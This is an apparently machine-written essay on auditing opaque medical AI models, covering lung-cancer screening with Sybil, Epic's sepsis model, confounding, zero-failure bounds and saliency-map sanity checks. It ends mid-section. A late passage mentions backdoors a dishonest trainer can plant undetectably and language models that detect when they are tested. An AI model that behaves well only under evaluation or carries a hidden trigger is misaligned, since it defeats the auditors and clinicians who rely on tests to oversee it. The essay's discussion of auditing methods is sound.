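# Auditing opaque neural networks and tracing the effects of their decisions years later, with medicine as the main case

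## An opaque model, a medical decision and an outcome years later

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a medical scan, into an output, such as a risk of cancer, through a long series of calculations. The numbers that govern those calculations come from data, whereas in older software a programmer would have written them. There are often millions of these numbers, and the model is called opaque because nobody can use them to explain, in terms a doctor could check, how it gets from the scan to the risk. In an audit, someone other than the builder checks whether stated claims about a model are true. In medicine those claims also cover effects on patients, because a score can change who gets a further test or treatment, and that change may determine whether a patient is alive ten years later.

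Lung cancer screening has every step of this sequence. Sybil is a neural network that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image of the chest. *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as among the most advanced automated screening tools. Suppose a clinic uses Sybil to calculate a risk score from a former smoker's scan. A radiologist reads the scan with the score beside it, notices a small lump (a nodule), and either orders a biopsy or sends the patient home until next year's scan. If the biopsy finds cancer, a surgeon removes it. Ten years later, the patient is alive, has died of the cancer, or has died of something else.

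### How a network gets its rule

A network is trained on labelled cases. For Sybil, these were scans from the National Lung Screening Trial and records of who later had cancer. Sobieski and colleagues report over 28,000 scans, while *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* (2025) reports around 15,000. Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the result on, often after setting negative values to zero. The last layer outputs a risk between 0 and 1.

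At the start the weights are more or less random, and so are the risks. The training program compares each risk with what happened to that person and computes a penalty. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true outcome: if the person did get cancer, a risk of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the penalty, and the program moves each weight a little that way:

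new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the penalty

Training repeats this with further batches of cases, many thousands of times, until the penalty stops falling. Each weight has its value because that value, together with those of all the other weights, made the error smaller. Nothing in the procedure ties a weight to a named medical concept.

A simple scoring formula, invented here for comparison, might give two points for thirty years of smoking, three for a nodule wider than 8 mm and one for a nodule in an upper lobe of the lung, and recommend a biopsy at four points or more. A doctor can calculate the score by hand, object to any of the criteria, and see that family history is missing. Older, real formulas for lung nodules also count an upper-lobe position as a sign of malignancy. Sybil's scores rise more for nodules in the upper lobes too, but Sobieski and colleagues had to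 insert artificial nodules into scans roughly 200,000 times and record how the score changed to find that out.

A longer rule isn't always better. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a list of three if-then rules that predicts rearrest from only a person's age and number of past crimes. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use for the same purpose and that relies on more than 130 factors. Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts such as age, and she grants that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision. Opaque models are therefore harder to avoid in screening, where the data are medical images.

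### Opacity, secrecy and lack of skill

A model may be opaque because the company keeps it secret, because the reader does not know how to program, or because the function is too complicated for anyone to understand. According to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (2023), regulation can reduce secrecy and education can address the lack of skill, but complexity is inherent to machine learning. The last claim is too broad. Some learned models are complex, especially deep networks, but an algorithm also found Rudin's three rules in data, and anyone can read those.

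Sybil is a clear example of a model that is opaque without being secret. It is open-source, so anyone can download its weights, but even an expert who examines all of them can't say why one patient scored higher than another. COMPAS is secret, so outsiders don't know its formula, which might be quite simple. A court could settle the matter by ordering its disclosure, but such an order wouldn't help explain Sybil's scores because its weights are already public.

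*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) also uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot work out how the data led to a model's particular weights. Small changes to the data, even to the order of the cases, can produce different weights. Inference opacity means that experts cannot work out why a particular input gives a particular output, and keeping every training scan does not by itself explain a patient's score.

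### Accuracy, reliance and effect

Someone examining the clinic's use of Sybil could ask whether the score is accurate, what in the scan it depends on, or how using it affects patients. People arguing about medical AI often confuse these questions, usually by treating evidence of accuracy as evidence of benefit.

A model's accuracy depends on which patients it is tested on and how many years ahead it predicts. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who went on to have cancer got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* (2023) covers 10,573 scans from one health system, on which Sybil's AUC for cancer within one year was 0.89 in both women and men. For cancer within six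 years, it was 0.87 in women and 0.79 in men. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* (2025) reports a one-year AUC of only 0.67 in a hospital group whose nodules had persisted. Many of those patients had scans with contrast dye, unlike Sybil's training scans, but excluding those patients raised the AUC by just 0.01.

An AUC doesn't show which parts of a scan produced a model's scores. Sobieski and colleagues describe a patient with cancer whom Sybil rightly put at high risk, although nearly all of the score came from parts of the scan outside the malignant nodules. In a patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from ECG electrodes, the heart sensors stuck to the skin. These are single cases, found with partly synthetic scans, and they don't show how often this happens. The same audit found that in most scans Sybil's score was close to the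 sum of a background term and one contribution per nodule, which is reassuring. Still, the electrodes are a reason for caution about accuracy figures, because if a hospital's sicker patients are the ones who wear them, responding to electrodes will raise a model's AUC there.

An accurate model can still harm patients when doctors act on its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with a good outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now withholds radiotherapy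 from the patients who would have benefited and gives it to those who gain nothing from it.

Someone monitoring a model's AUC could report an improvement even when using the model causes more deaths. In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for the slow group, but without it only 30 of the fast group survive. If doctors use the model to withhold radiotherapy from the fast group, 20 more patients die, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

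Inspecting the model would not have helped either. It uses one variable, tumour growth, which has an obvious medical bearing on survival, and its rule fits on one line. The model was accurate, but its use killed people because nobody had asked how the treatment affects the patients who would lose it.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove something odder about calibration, the property that of the patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent, 20 per cent have the event. In their simple setting, where the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only where treatment has no effect. A model that saves lives should therefore start to look wrong, since some of the people it marked for death are alive.

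Doctors can also know that a treatment works without knowing how. Edward Jenner vaccinated against smallpox before anyone had discovered viruses, and Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, notes that doctors still rely on tests to prescribe drugs whose mechanism is barely understood. Whether medicine should accept models on the same basis is still disputed. *Lost in digitalization* (2026) discusses this question under the label "proof is in the pudding".

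The score affects patients only through what the radiologist does with it. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe a dilemma in which clinicians either form their own opinion, so that the software adds little, or accept its advice blindly. This is a bit stark, since a doctor might treat the score as one piece of evidence among several. But to weigh it properly, she would need to know what it already includes. Rudin makes the same point about judges, who are supposed to combine a COMPAS score with the seriousness of the current crime and may not know that the score leaves that out. Similarly, a radiologist who spots a worrying nodule cannot tell whether the score already reflects it. Two clinics with the same software may therefore use it differently, and its effect on patients will differ too.

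### The outcome nobody observes

Suppose the patient goes home without a biopsy and dies of lung cancer in the eighth year. People will ask whether she would have lived if the radiologist had ordered one. Her counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to her under the other decision. In the standard notation, given by Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023) in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and the effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can compute the difference for one person, and researchers use averages over groups instead.

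Comparing the average outcomes of people who had the biopsy with those of people who didn't can make a helpful biopsy look harmful, or a harmful one look helpful. In an invented example, a clinic follows 1,000 patients for ten years.

| | Had the biopsy | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy smokers | 400 people, 120 deaths (30%) | 100 people, 40 deaths (40%) |
| Light smokers | 100 people, 5 deaths (5%) | 400 people, 40 deaths (10%) |
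| Everyone | 500 people, 125 deaths (25%) | 500 people, 80 deaths (16%) |

Heavy smokers who had a biopsy died less often than heavy smokers who didn't, and the same is true of light smokers. In the bottom row, the patients who had a biopsy died more often, because heavy smoking made both a biopsy and death more likely. Statisticians call it confounding when a common cause makes the decision and the outcome move together like this. If smoking were the only common cause, biopsies for all 1,000 patients would have led to 175 deaths, and no biopsies to 250.

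A good risk score makes confounding worse. Clinics use it to choose the people most likely to fall ill for the test, so the tested group will look unhealthy however much the test helps. If the clinic kept the scores, an analyst can at least compare people with similar scores. Otherwise she has to guess what drove the decisions, and her guess will be poor because the model is opaque.

Ganguly and colleagues set out Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's ladder, which has rungs for seeing, doing and imagining. Measuring a model's accuracy requires only seeing which scores went with which outcomes. Finding the effect of using the model requires doing, and working out whether a particular patient would have lived requires imagining. What the score depends on is also a causal question, but it concerns the program. An auditor can test it by removing the electrodes from a patient's image and running the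 model again, whereas nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently. The test works as long as the model is "locked", which *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* (2023) explains as giving the same result whenever it gets the same input.

### Why delay hides causes

Some effects are easy to see. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023), in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, point out that a control group adds nothing if untreated patients almost always die within a short time. When the cancer drug dostarlimab made rectal tumours disappear in all of the first 12 patients, doctors hardly needed statistics to notice. But treatment effects are often modest, as *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* (2022) notes in discussing the same drug. The effect of a decision about a biopsy is modest and also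 appears late.

The effect of a decision is harder to detect years later partly because deaths from other causes accumulate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a decision prevents ten deaths among a thousand people. If other causes kill about ten in a thousand over the period, two such groups will typically differ by four or five deaths through chance alone, so a gap of ten might stand out. Over a decade, other causes might kill 200 in each group. The typical chance difference would then be about 18 deaths, enough to hide the ten that the decision prevented.

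The groups also change over the years. Patients move away, and the clinic never hears what became of them. If a man dies of a heart attack in the third year, no one can learn whether the radiologist's decision would have led to his death from lung cancer in the eighth. Patients who stay have more scans, read by other doctors, and get drugs that did not exist when they received their first score. The radiologist who sent a patient home may have retired before the outcome is known, so she learns nothing from the case. The harm may also fall on someone other than the patient. Doctors gave the hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women, and it injured their daughters.

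The model also changes over time. Regulators expect developers to update these products after approval, so the version an investigator finds may never have scored the patient in question. If the clinic has overwritten the old weights, or kept the scan but not the score, the investigator loses the advantage of being able to run the model again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that comparing the years before and after the model's introduction doesn't isolate its effect, because other policies change over the same years and outcomes drift anyway.

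Using a model can also prevent people from collecting evidence that it is wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. Stem-cell transplant patients with failing lungs fall below that threshold. If the machines later improved, many of these patients might survive on them, but nobody would find out because none of them would receive the treatment.

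For a slow disease, the warning may come too late. In 1976 *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* recommended that cancer trials enrol patients as fast as possible, so that enrolment ends before any trend appears and no doctor has to assign a patient to the treatment that seems to be doing worse. That timing is convenient in a trial, but a clinic that scores every patient from the first day ends up with it unplanned, and the model will have influenced thousands of decisions before anyone can count the deaths.

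## Testing a model from the outside

An auditor can find some of a model's faults long before anyone can count deaths, by running the model on old scans from patients whose outcomes are on record and comparing its scores with those outcomes. This requires only black-box access, which means she can submit cases and read the model's answers without seeing its weights.

### From a claim to a report

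*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out an audit procedure that both hospitals and developers can follow. It adapts a more general procedure by Raji and colleagues, and its running example is an audit of a model that detects hip fractures.

The auditor starts by writing down exactly what the model is claimed to do. "Detects hip fractures" is too vague to test. The hip audit also recorded what follows a positive result (admission under the orthopaedic team, with more imaging if necessary) and what the hospital hoped to gain, such as faster surgery. The claim should also specify the patients, because the same result can matter more for one group than another. Sybil's low AUC in hospital patients with persistent nodules is strong evidence against a claim about those patients, but much weaker evidence against a claim about screening.

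She then lists the ways in which the model, or the people and machines around it, could go wrong. Liu and colleagues borrow a method from engineering, failure modes and effects analysis, in which the auditor scores each possible failure for severity and frequency and ranks the failures by the combined score. In the hip audit both scores ran from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. The auditor uses the ranking only to decide what to test first, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating any value as a threshold for safety. The method normally includes a third score for how likely staff are to catch the failure before it does harm. The hip auditor left it out because staff could not easily catch most of the failures, so nearly all of them would have scored the same. Leaving it out was a reasonable way to simplify the ranking,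 but the report should say near the top that staff could not easily catch most of the failures.

Before testing, the auditor collects the model's version number, earlier evaluations and a description of the training data. Liu and colleagues give the complete training data a low priority, because a network can make almost no errors on the cases it learned from and still do badly on others.

The first test uses held-out data, which are cases the developer kept back from the same source as the training cases. External validation then uses patients from other places or periods. In both, the auditor should read the errors one by one as well as count them. The hip model had an overall error rate of 2.5 per cent, but its errors included a suspicious number of abnormal bones, for instance from Paget's disease. The audit team therefore labelled every abnormal hip in the data and found an error rate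 of 50 per cent among them, no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. A high error rate in a small group has little effect on the overall rate. If abnormal hips made up one case in a hundred (an invented share), getting half of them wrong would add only about half a percentage point to the overall rate.

Age, sex and hospital are easy subgroups to test because most databases record them. Doctors may worry more about groups that nobody has labelled, such as patients who already have a chest drain when the X-ray is taken to look for a collapsed lung. The more groups an auditor checks, the more false alarms she will get. With twenty independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a bad subgroup result as a lead to confirm in a larger sample.

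In a stress test, the auditor chooses or alters cases to look for failures in the model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, count subgroup comparisons as stress tests. An auditor can also change the whole test set in a known way, for example by adding noise to the images or using another scanner. Another method is to change one feature of a single case that shouldn't affect the output and check whether it does.

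The auditor ends by reporting what she found and recommending what to do about it. A developer can retrain the model or move the threshold for a positive result. A hospital can't retrain the model, but it can require a second reader, stop using the model for some patients, or withdraw it. The audit of the hip model recommended monitoring cases with deformed bones, and excluding them from the intended use if the fault proved real. Liu and colleagues worry that such exclusions could create a two-tier service. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a level of performance below which the hospital switches the model off. This seems wise, because people find it hard to withdraw a tool once their daily work depends on it.

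Later studies have added to this template. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a model silently for more than five months, so the hospitals stored its scores but did not show them to doctors. They reported the results under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models. Liu and colleagues left open who should do the auditing, since few people have both clinical and technical training.

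### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a model gets through 3,000 test cases without a single failure. If it really fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance of a clean run over n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors in a test of 3,000 cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than the bound, fewer than one such test in twenty would find no failures. But a rate of 0.1 per cent still means 1,000 failures in a million patients, and the test can't rule that out.

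| Cases tested, no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per million patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The top row matters because a group that makes up 1 per cent of the 3,000 cases has only 30 members in the test. The model could make no errors on those 30 and still fail on nearly one in ten of the group as a whole. To lower the bound on the group's failure rate to 0.1 per cent, the auditor would need 3,000 members, or 300,000 cases in all if she samples patients at random. She would need far fewer cases if she sought out members of the group instead.

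Liu and colleagues reproduce real results of this kind for a model that looks for diabetic eye disease. The model caught every eye that needed a referral in both the Singapore Chinese Eye Study and a dataset from the University of Hong Kong. The lower end of the 95 per cent interval for sensitivity, the share of such eyes that the model catches, was 92.5 per cent in Singapore and 99.0 per cent in Hong Kong, where more eyes needed a referral.

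The bound holds only if the test cases are drawn independently from the patients the model will serve, so ten scans of one patient don't count as ten cases. The auditor must also be able to recognise a failure, which is difficult with slow diseases. To check a prediction of six-year cancer risk, she needs scans that are at least six years old, taken on older scanners from patients who had older treatments. Test cases therefore resemble current patients less as the forecast gets longer.

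### Equal scores, different rules

An auditor can't tell from good results on held-out data which rule the network learned. In an invented example, blood markers A and B are equal in every patient at the training hospital. The rules "risk = A", "risk = B" and "risk = the average of A and B" make identical predictions for these patients, so no amount of testing on them can show which rule the network uses. At a second hospital, many patients take a drug that lowers B. A patient there with A at 0.8 and B at 0.2 gets a predicted risk of 0.8, 0.2 or 0.5, depending on which rule the network happened to learn.

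D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Deep networks are especially prone to this because they have so many weights to adjust. The team repeatedly trained networks for medical imaging, health records and other tasks, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights. The resulting networks did equally well on held-out data but performed differently on stress tests.

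The disagreement between copies is the important part of the finding. If the training data were misleading, for example because they contained a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label but has no medical bearing on it), one would expect every copy to go wrong in much the same way. The copies disagreed here because the data did not determine what they should learn, which left the result to chance.

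An audit therefore covers one particular set of weights. If a vendor retrains a model with the same code and data and gets the same AUC to three decimal places, the hospital still has a new model with untested behavior. The auditor should repeat the stress tests as well as the accuracy tests. If the developer will train several copies, the auditor can also compare their scores for each patient. Wide disagreement would be a sign that the training data did not determine the answer.

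D'Amour and colleagues also report that pushing a model towards the required behaviour need not make it less accurate on held-out data. When many models share the highest accuracy, a developer can pick one that also passes the stress tests.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, also supplies a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model's first version, which hundreds of hospitals used, was a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) rather than a deep network. But it was proprietary, and outsiders tested it the same way they would test a network.

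In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and at the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about 12 per cent of which involved sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an alert would have been most useful.

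The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and left out scores from after the clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. That assessment is generous, because hospitals wanted a warning before their doctors noticed anything, and Epic's figure did not measure whether the tool provided one.

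This hospital's result wasn't unusual. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's end-of-life index also did much worse than advertised, with an AUC of 0.76 instead of 0.89. Its general deterioration index did about as well as the company said, so a hospital can't correct every vendor's figures by subtracting the same amount.

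Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals adjust it to their own past patients before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

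It still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged visits involved sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could have missed many more cases or received far more alerts. Epic also advises ignoring scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. The results therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour, who made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

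Doctors could see the new version's alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study defined sepsis partly by those orders, so the alerts could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which is some evidence against this.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the second version silently in nine hospitals, for 198,494 visits. Scored against three standard definitions of sepsis, it had AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they used only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a blood test for suspected sepsis. It was also 0.75 among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department.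 Very few of these patients had sepsis, and ranking them low raises a model's AUC. A vendor could truthfully quote 0.75 or 0.94 for the same model in the same hospitals, depending on the definition of sepsis and which scores or patients it included.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the analyst counts the scores. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many studies judge the model once per patient, but a nurse sees a stream of scores. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately over the whole stay, the new version's AUCs fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. A claim about accuracy should therefore specify the patients, the definition of the disease, the time of the prediction and whether it counts patients or individual scores. Even then, the claim does not cover survival, which Wong and colleagues did not design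 their study to measure.

### Crash tests, drugs and networks

With the sepsis model, each hospital had to check the results for itself. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that deep learning has a more basic problem, because no test of a network can show how it will behave on new cases. In their first example, a regulator crashes a car at 50 km/h, and Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) implies that the forces in a slower crash will be smaller. One test therefore covers many crashes that nobody has staged. Their drug example is dosing by body weight, where the regulator can use pharmacology to decide which patients to include in a trial and which future patients the results apply to.

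There is no such theory for a neural network. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy on a short list of requests, where all the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help". A model that refuses any request containing that word passes the test, then gives bomb-making instructions to a child who phrases the request differently. They conclude that a benchmark of any size may not predict future behaviour, and that a human should have to approve every output in high-risk uses such as medical devices.

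Drugs are an awkward comparison for critics of opaque models, since doctors prescribe some whose mechanism they barely understand. The main justification is the randomised trial, which can show that a drug works in a group of patients without showing how. Similarly, the zero-failure bound holds for any model, whatever its internal rule, if the test cases are a random sample of the patients whom the model will serve. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulated drugs have side effects that nobody can explain, but reply that regulators at least work from the best causal theory available. Yet their own example is thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. Afterwards the American regulator demanded more rigorous trials and proof of both safety and efficacy, but did not require companies to explain how their drugs worked.

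Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a benchmark end up fitting the model to the benchmark. The solution is to test it on patients whose records the developer has never had.

Their argument is much stronger for patients unlike those in the test. Even when a drug's mechanism is unknown, every tablet contains the same compound, and general pharmacology gives reason to expect someone who weighs 71 kg to respond much like someone who weighs 70 kg. Liu and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that an AI system's output depends on fine variations in each patient's data, and that differences too subtle for a person to notice can cause a serious error. Doctors have no comparable body of knowledge for judging which differences between two scans are safe to ignore. So a good result justifies using a network on patients and scanners like those in the test, and a new scanner or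 patient group requires a new test. A careful doctor would also hesitate to give children a poorly understood drug tested only in adults, but she can easily recognize a child, while she may be unable to see the change that causes a network to fail.

Human approval helps less than Stanovsky and colleagues suggest. They themselves worry about operators who approve without checking, and a radiologist who can't tell when a score is wrong has little basis for approving it.

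### What more access adds

Almost all of these tests need only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the actual system, not just a description of it. Liu and colleagues go further, saying that an auditor who can submit new cases gets most of the benefit of seeing the code and the weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

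| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The output for any input she submits | Accuracy tests, subgroup tests, most stress tests |
| White-box | The weights and internal activations as well | Faster searches for failures, study of the internal calculations, further training to bring out hidden abilities |
| Training data and documents | Data, code, design decisions, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its source, choosing tests that the developer skipped |

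Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits mainly because there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A CT scan with 200 slices of 512 by 512 points has about 52 million points. To learn how a small change at each point would affect the score, a black-box auditor would have to alter the points one at a time and run the model 52 million times. An auditor who has the weights can calculate all 52 million effects in one backward pass through the network, using the same calculus as training. This makes searches for damaging inputs much quicker, and those searches find failures that ordinary test sets miss.

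Companies often refuse to share a model's weights because the weights are valuable. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy it. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had, which is easy to do and would stop readers from mistaking a brief black-box check for a full inspection.

Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned with errors on the patients a hospital sees, while Casper and colleagues also worry about rare failures and about people who try to cause failures. This difference explains much of their disagreement. For a medical model, patients with reliable outcome data are often harder to get than the weights. The Michigan team did not need the weights of Epic's sepsis model to show that it performed badly. Documents might have helped them more, because anyone who read that the training labels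 came from billing codes, with sepsis onset dated by the clinician's own actions, would have had good reason to doubt the advertised AUC before scoring any patients.

Some faults would escape even an auditor with full access to the finished model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, in a large class of networks, a dishonest trainer can plant behaviour that no test can reliably find, even one with access to all the weights. Some recent language models can also detect when they are being tested, so their good behaviour during an audit is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Accidental faults are different because nobody designed them to escape detection. The hip model's trouble with abnormal bones became clear as soon as someone read through its errors and labelled the relevant patients.

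## Getting explanations from the network

The hip audit found that a model failed on abnormal bones, but it did not show what in those X-rays misled the model. To investigate, an auditor can compute a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. With white-box access, she can also try to read the network's internal calculations. If the model is a language model, she can ask it to write out its reasoning. These methods easily produce something that looks like an explanation, but it is much harder to check that the explanation is true of the model.

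### Dividing a score among the inputs

The best-known attribution method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the players who earned it. Here the players are the features of the input, and the profit is the gap between this patient's score and the average score. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S have this patient's values and all the others have values taken from other patients. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

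φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from adding the feature, over every order in which one could add them all.

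A hypothetical model predicts lung cancer from two features, a wide nodule and heavy smoking. The average risk it predicts is 2 per cent. The average rises to 10 per cent with one patient's nodule and other people's smoking histories, and to 4 per cent with her smoking history and other people's nodules. With both of her own values, the predicted risk is 20 per cent.

| Order | Points added by the nodule | Points added by smoking |
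|---|---|---|
| Nodule first | 10 − 2 = 8 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Smoking first | 20 − 4 = 16 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 12 | 6 |

The two values add up to 18 points, the full difference between 2 and 20. This property, called completeness, is a large part of the method's appeal because it leaves none of the score unexplained. But in this model smoking adds 2 points without the patient's nodule and 10 points with it. The 6 points assigned to smoking are the average of the two, which hides a difference a doctor might want to know about.

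With two features there are four sets to evaluate, but with thirty there are over a billion, so SHAP, the usual method, approximates the Shapley values. Mixing one patient's data with another's also makes the model score people who couldn't exist, such as a thirty-year-old man who has smoked for forty years.

For images, software usually displays attributions as a heat map over the scan. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) describes many ways to compute one. The simplest uses the gradient, colouring each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the output. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation produces a sharper map by discarding negative values while working backwards through the network. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, so its map is coarser. Another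 method covers part of the image and records how far the model's confidence falls.

### Heat maps of untrained networks

These methods can give quite different maps of the same scan, and nobody has a correct map to compare them with. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether a heat map depends on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map each time. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, so the map should change a great deal.

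Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however many layers they scrambled. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any learning. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird in one test image was still visible after several rounds of scrambling, so someone judging by eye could have accepted the map. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it, no longer matched the original.

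In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised them. This network can't have learned what the images show, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of them. The medical equivalent would be a heat map that highlights a nodule equally well for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

The verdict on guided backpropagation may be too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the check's result depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. So an auditor should run the check on images like the ones she cares about. Even then, passing shows only that the map depends on the weights.

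### One attribution, several behaviours

An attribution can also be computed correctly and still leave the auditor's question unanswered. Suppose three models each predict a patient's risk of death from a single blood marker. The patient's marker is 8, and the baseline is a person with a marker of 2. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the patient's predicted risk minus the baseline person's predicted risk.

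| Model | Risk at 2 (baseline) | Risk at 5 | Risk at 8 (patient) | Attribution to the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| U-shaped | 10% | 4% | 10% | 0 |
| Hump-shaped | 10% | 16% | 10% | 0 |

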